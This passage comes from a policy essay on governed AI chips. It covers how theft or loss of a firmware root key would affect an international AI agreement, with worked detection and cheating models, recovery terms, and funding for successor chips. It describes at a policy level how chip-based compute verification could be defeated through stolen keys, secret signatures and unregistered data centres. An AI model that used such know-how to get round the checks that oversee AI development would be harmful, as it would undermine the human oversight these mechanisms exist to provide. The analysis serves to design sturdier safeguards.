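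If states share control so that every approver must sign an update, a thief with one approver's key can't change the rules. He gains little, and the state that lost the key has little reason to hide the loss. But if the agreement lets any single approver extend the current firmware, the thief could keep his own chips on old, looser rules after everyone else had updated. Requiring a majority for extensions would prevent this.

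A destroyed key could do more damage than a stolen one. No new version could get all the signatures it needed, and every chip would lock down when the current version expired unless the remaining approvers could extend it. The other members would blame the state that lost its key, and some would suspect it of destroying the key on purpose to gain leverage in negotiations.

A state could also secretly sign an extension for its own data centres and, if someone noticed, claim that a thief had used its key. Aarne and Petrie discuss such secret signatures and suggest keeping each approver's key inside a device that numbers everything it signs. If the device worked, a gap in the numbers would suggest that the state had left a signature out of its records. Two signatures with the same number would suggest that someone had copied the key.

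### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a state has three independent sources of evidence about whether its rival is complying. Chips detect a violation with a probability of 0.8, inspections with 0.5 and intelligence with 0.4. The chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the chance of detection is 0.94. If a stolen key makes the chips' reports worthless, the chance of missing a violation rises to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the chance of detection falls to 0.70.

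The state gets a benefit of 1 from the agreement and loses 20 if its rival cheats undetected. It stays in the agreement if

1 > (chance that cheating goes undetected) × (chance that the rival cheats) × 20.

| Evidence the state can rely on | Chance that cheating goes undetected | Chance that the rival cheats | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, inspections and intelligence | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.12 | Stays |
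| Inspections and intelligence | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Stays |
| Inspections and intelligence | 0.30 | 0.3 | 1.8 | Leaves |
| Chips only, before the theft | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Stays |
| Chips only, after the theft | 1.00 | 0.1 | 2.0 | Leaves |

The theft makes the expected loss five times as large, but the state still has reason to stay unless it thinks the chance that its rival will cheat is above about 17%. Suspicion alone would not make it leave either, since with all three sources working, the expected loss is only 0.36 even if the chance of cheating is 30%. The agreement ends because the state loses evidence and becomes more suspicious at the same time, so it matters a great deal how the key was lost. A public leak might barely change the state's view of its rival, while evidence that the rival had stolen the key could easily raise the state's estimate of the chance of cheating from 10%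 to 30%.

If the state doesn't know about the theft, it stays in the agreement only because it still calculates an expected loss of 0.12, when the true figure is at least 0.6.

The rival may also become more likely to cheat, because it is less likely to be caught. Aarne and Petrie model this temptation for two blocs. Each bloc values the agreement at 1, winning an unrestricted AI race at *W*, and losing it at 0. An unrestricted race has a probability *d* of ending in a catastrophe, which is also worth 0 to both. If the bloc that cheats first wins with probability *p*, cheating doesn't pay as long as

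*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1.

They take *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1 as reasonable values, which makes the agreement stable while *p* is below 0.74. A stolen key would increase *p*, because the cheating state could build a longer lead before anyone noticed. If *p* rose from 0.6 to 0.8, the left side would rise from 0.81 to 1.08, and a state would gain by cheating.

The result depends heavily on how much a government wants to win. If *W* is 2, the limit on *p* falls to about 0.56, and even a small advantage for the first state to cheat could end the agreement. Aarne and Petrie concede that the model is simplistic. In particular, it treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, so it probably understates how attractive some governments would find an unrestricted race.

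### When other evidence depends on the same key

The worked example multiplies the three chances of missing a violation, which is correct only if the sources fail independently. They would not be independent if inspectors also relied on the stolen key. An inspector can't easily tell a genuine processor from an altered one by looking at it, so he might check the chip's signed identification. The cameras and electronic seals in the data centre might also sign their records with keys that the same root key certifies. A thief could then deceive the inspectors as well as the remote verifiers.

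If the theft made inspections as worthless as the chips' reports, the state would have only intelligence to detect cheating and would miss it with a probability of 0.6. The expected loss would be 0.6 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.2, so the state would leave even though it was no more suspicious of its rival than before.

The network taps and power sensors that Baker and colleagues propose are separate devices, so they could provide independent evidence. They would lose that independence if states bought them from the chipmaker and let them depend on its root key. Having different organisations make them, with separate keys, would be safer.

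Even sources of evidence that don't depend on any key can fail at the same time. A secret data centre using unregistered chips would escape both the chips' reports and routine inspections, so intelligence agencies would have to find it. The chance of detection would then be lower than 0.94 even before a key was stolen, and the theft would not change it.

### Terms to agree before a theft

Aarne and Petrie discuss recovery only briefly. They think an agreement could survive a violation that had not given one side too large an advantage, and that the offender could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust. But this assumes that the members know who the offender is. Members could instead agree beforehand on steps that would begin whether or not the offender had been identified.

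A member that learned of a compromise would first have to tell the others, within a few days, which public key was affected and since when. DigiNotar kept its compromise quiet for weeks while someone used one of its forged certificates. The planned US-China incident channel could carry such a warning, although neither government's announcement mentions chips. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments should be used to talking before a crisis, and that applies here. If the first serious message on the channel were that an American root key had been compromised, Beijing might well suspect a trick.

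A member that had stolen the key would not report itself, and a victim might prefer to watch the thief in secret. A duty to notify would therefore work best for accidental losses. To encourage honesty, the agreement could state that losing the key is not itself a violation if the member reports the loss promptly.

A joint investigation should start automatically, because the INF Treaty's commission could act only with both sides' consent. That commission never resolved the missile dispute. The members would need to decide in advance who could examine the key holder's systems and how soon. They could also require the key holder to send every member a daily hash of its signing log. The hash would not reveal the log's contents, but it would let investigators check later whether anyone had changed earlier entries.

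Some members might refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues point out that states could presume that a member that refuses has violated the agreement, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a violation. The second option seems better for a stolen key, because an innocent government could have good reasons to keep foreigners out of a military data centre. Other members could then penalise the refusal without claiming to know who stole the key.

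A temporary suspension should apply only to the chips' reports, leaving the limits on AI in force while extra inspections fill the gap. In the worked example, a state leaves the agreement if it has lost the chips' reports and thinks its rival has a 0.3 chance of cheating. If extra visits raised the inspectors' chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.75, the state's expected loss would fall from 1.8 to 0.9, and it would stay. The inspectors would need training, visas and a reliable list of sites before the theft, because they could hardly negotiate access during the crisis.

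A ruleset-based agreement would also need to specify what the chips should do during the investigation. If the firmware expired before it ended, honest members' chips would lock down, while a thief with the root key could load firmware that never expired. The approvers should therefore be able to extend the current version's validity quickly, even though it might contain the flaw they were investigating.

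**Withdrawal** is the hardest term to set. The United States gave six months' notice before it left the INF Treaty, but a forbidden training run could finish in less time. Very short notice is also risky. Aarne and Petrie warn that members of a verification-based agreement would still have large amounts of unrestricted computing power, which they could use for forbidden work as soon as the agreement ended. The agreement could allow withdrawal over a compromised key only if the suspension expired without an adequate replacement for the chips' reports, and could require inspections to continue throughout the notice period. No clause could force a frightened government to wait, but inspectors already working in its rival's data centres might persuade it that it could safely wait a few more weeks.

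## Who would pay for the next generation of governed chips

Extra inspections might preserve an agreement after a root key compromise, but they can't put a new key into chips already sold. In most designs, replacing the key requires new chips, and somebody has to pay to design them years before they ship. Chipmakers have paid for most of today's security functions because cloud customers wanted them. Governments want stronger protection than those customers do, but there is little confirmed public funding for it.

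### Who pays now

Nvidia's spending is the easiest to trace to actual products. It developed secure boot and attestation for commercial reasons, and it gives customers its location tool, Fleet Intelligence, for free, so it has to cover the tool's cost from processor sales. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company is also creating a team for national security and global intelligence. According to TechRadar, Nvidia will inspect customers' sites after delivery and appoint a chief compliance officer.

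*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank IAPS, estimates that the software for a location check would cost less than $1 million. Senator Jim Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against just one of his export bills, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both figures are rough, but the cost of the software is unlikely to be what deters a company of Nvidia's size.

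New hardware would cost far more, and who is paying for it is much less clear. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a 2024 working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, urged the US government to fund research through bodies including NIST, the National Semiconductor Technology Center and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. It is unclear how much these bodies have since spent on governed chips, or how much philanthropies have. Outsiders would struggle to notice if this funding fell after a compromise, because there is no clear public figure for what it was before.

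### Paying before the first chips have proved themselves

Backers of a software check don't have to wait long. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes methods that the government could put in place in about a year. The March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department the same period to require a basic mechanism, using techniques already feasible when the Act becomes law. The department would then have until the end of the second year to assess stronger mechanisms, and two more years to require them. If Congress enacted that text in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2030.

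On-chip metering is slower still, taking an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach wide use. If a funder waited until one generation was in wide use before paying for the next, the second would reach wide use 11 to 16 years after work on the first began. To avoid that delay, the funder has to commit money to the second design while the first is still in development or has just gone on sale.

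O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that, because lead times are long, researchers can't simply react to events and should build tools that governments can later choose whether to use. This is sensible, but a budget committee would have to pay for something it may never need, and a recent root key theft would make the committee harder to persuade.

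Ansari adds that governments can control AI through hardware only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, a period that may last only about as long as the research would take. Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who opposes the Act, writes in Townhall that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. If a funder paused for several years after a compromise, buyers might by then be able to get chips from a manufacturer outside the scheme.

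Ansari suggests starting with the performance counters already in Nvidia's H100 and later adding a separate processor in a sealed case. The counters are the cheapest way to meter computation, but also the easiest to defeat, because firmware can access them and Nvidia designed them for debugging. The sealed processor would be more secure, though nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. The funder would be paying for the sealed processor while the counters were in use. If someone defeated the counters during that time, it would be embarrassing but poor evidence about the sealed processor's security.

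### The industry's objection, and the reply

In its statement against the Chip Security Act, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that rushing costly, unproven features into law could undermine global trust in American chips.

"Untested" is a fair description of the hardware proposals, most of which exist only on paper, but "infeasible" is harder to defend for location checks. Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia representatives told him that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so this is one supporter's recollection. Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad is better evidence,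 although a tool that works with cooperative customers might not work against smugglers.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise discusses with Tavenner (2026) a study he and two co-authors did at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The team considered five kinds of check and found that only physical inspections and signal-timing checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. The team still found serious limitations in signal timing and recommends inspections as a supplement. If a stolen key made the timing checks worthless, the government would have to fall back on inspections, which cost more for each diverted chip they find.

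The industry's point about trust matters more for the next generation of chips, because foreign sales help pay for it. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a government mandate would make American chips look like instruments of American control. Tiahrt compares the Act with a law he voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers began to advertise satellites without American parts, and Congress took nearly 15 years to reform the rules. His comparison fits the AI Overwatch Act better, since that bill would block sales. A location check allows the sale, though some buyers may still go elsewhere to avoid it.

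Supporters reply that verification would increase exports. According to the Center for AI Safety, without verification officials must either restrict sales broadly, which drives buyers to Chinese chips, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling. The original bill from Rep. Huizenga's office likewise expressed hope that more countries would receive larger shipments. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology* (2026), co-written by GeoComply, urged Congress to pass the Act. GeoComply sells location checks and would presumably profit from a mandate.

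None of this commits the government to approving any extra shipments. An effective check could also lose chipmakers sales before it brought them new ones, a reason for reluctance that their trade association doesn't mention. By one estimate that Tavenner cites, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and the manufacturers had already collected their money for those chips.

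### Reasons to keep paying after a theft

A legal duty would keep chipmakers paying for some form of verification, but not necessarily for better chips. Under the March text, the Commerce Department must require a basic mechanism but may choose whether to require a stronger one. If the department fell back on audits after a theft, chipmakers could obey the law without designing a successor.

Permission to export is probably a stronger motive. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related parties. If officials granted these licences more readily for chips that could prove their location, a chipmaker would want to restore that ability quickly after a root key was stolen. In 2024, CNAS similarly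 suggested exempting chips with agreed security features from new restrictions. Senator Cotton's 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary suggested faster customs clearance for such chips in Malaysia.

A serious compromise could remove the same incentive. O'Gara and colleagues think officials might need extremely high confidence in the hardware before relaxing export controls. A stolen root key would damage that confidence, and officials might refuse export licences regardless of what the next chip could do. If they did, the chipmaker would gain no exports by paying for that chip.

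Customers would pay for part of a repair, as they did for Intel's SGX, though they did not want to save Nvidia's mining limiter. CNAS says that AI developers want stronger hardware to protect their models from theft, and that much of the research would also serve governance. O'Gara and colleagues mention another commercial use, which is to stop customers from using cheap gaming processors in data centres against the chipmaker's terms. In that case the chipmaker, like a government, needs protection against the chip's owner. But a company can stop enforcing its own terms whenever enforcement costs more than the extra sales bring in.

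Liability could give a chipmaker a reason to pay for new chips, because continuing to sell the old ones after learning that their root key had leaked would invite lawsuits. But nobody can sue a company over the failure of a mechanism it never offered, so a chipmaker with a free choice might leave the mechanism out.

Reputational concerns currently favour spending on the next generation of chips. Nvidia announced its new compliance measures three days before senators questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about export controls at a televised hearing, and it would look bad if it dropped them after a theft. The Act's backers in the US Senate wrote in March 2026 that "no tool is foolproof", so a compromise would be awkward for them but wouldn't contradict what they promised. After the 2017 flaw in its identity cards, Estonia's government had a reason beyond reputation to pay for new ones,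 because public services depended on the cards.

Philanthropies and research agencies could stop funding governed chips most easily, since they have no customers to keep and need no export licences. They are also best able to switch to a different design, because they have no existing product to defend.

### What one compromise should teach a funder

Suppose two funders each expect a 5% risk of a root key compromise in any year, a figure invented for illustration, but one is more confident in that estimate than the other. A Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), can represent each funder's belief. The funder reasons as if it had already seen *a* years with a compromise and *b* years without one, though *a* and *b* need not be whole numbers. The expected yearly risk is *a* / (*a* + *b*).

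The firm funder's belief about the yearly chance of a key compromise is Beta(1, 19), equivalent to 20 years of evidence. The loose funder's is Beta(0.2, 3.8), equivalent to only four. Both have a mean of 5%. Each safe year adds 1 to the second parameter, *b*, and each year with a compromise adds 1 to the first, *a*. Suppose two years pass safely and someone steals the key in the third. The firm funder's belief becomes Beta(2, 21), with a mean of 2/23, or about 9%. The loose funder's becomes Beta(1.2, 5.8), with a mean of 1.2/7, or about 17%.

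| | Firm funder | Loose funder |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly risk at the start | 5% | 5% |
| After two safe years | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| After a compromise in the third year | 8.7% | 17.1% |
| Chance of five safe years, as seen at the start | 77% | 77% |
| Chance of five safe years, as seen after the compromise | 63% | 39% |

The last two rows treat each estimate as a fixed rate, so the first figure is 0.95^5. Allowing for the funders' uncertainty about the true rate raises the chances after the compromise to 66% and 48%.

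Suppose a successor is worth its cost only if it has at least an even chance of five safe years. The firm funder pays and the loose one stops, although they began with the same estimate and saw the same events. The loose funder's decision is reasonable because it had little evidence to begin with, which is also why the two quiet years reassured it more. Most funders ought to be closer to the loose one because the technology is so new.

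The formula assumes that each year's chip faces the same risk, but a redesign would change that risk. If the new chip halved the loose funder's risk from 17.1% to about 8.6%, the chance of five safe years would rise from 39% to 64%, slightly better than the firm funder's figure without a redesign. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes a more radical change, a location check that recognises a processor by a fingerprint of its hardware, so an owner could not defeat it by extracting a stored key. In small-scale tests, the method re-identified up to 100% of processors. It would leave the firmware-signing key as exposed as before, and it might fail in ways that small tests don't reveal, so a funder should treat any estimate of its risk as uncertain.

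The cause of the theft matters for the same reason. If a thief bribed the only employee who could approve a signature, and the next generation needs approval from three separate organisations, the theft is weak evidence about the new chip. If the same office will guard the new key in the same way, 17.1% may be too low. If the theft is unexplained, the funder can't tell which case applies. The count of safe years may also be too high, because it includes any year in which a theft went unnoticed.

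### Would a breach bring in more money?

A compromise could also lead to more spending, because it would show that the danger is real. The Megaspeed scandal increased support for the Act in roughly this way, but it exposed a lack of verification, whereas a stolen root key would show that verification had failed. Nuclear safeguards are a less encouraging precedent, since inspectors gained new powers after Iraq much sooner than they got more money.

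Emergency spending after a key theft would be poor evidence of lasting support for governed chips. A chipmaker has to investigate the theft and replace what it can even if it plans to abandon the mechanism. Total spending on security could also rise while governed chips lost funding. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, has "extremely constrained resources", according to Transformer. Congress might respond to a theft by giving it more inspectors because it no longer trusted the chips.

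New funding for the successor design, such as research grants or contracts with chip designers, would be better evidence if it continued two or three years after the theft. It would need to exceed what the funders had planned before the theft. Comparing the programme with a similar one that had suffered no compromise would help to separate the effect of the theft from any general increase in spending on AI security.
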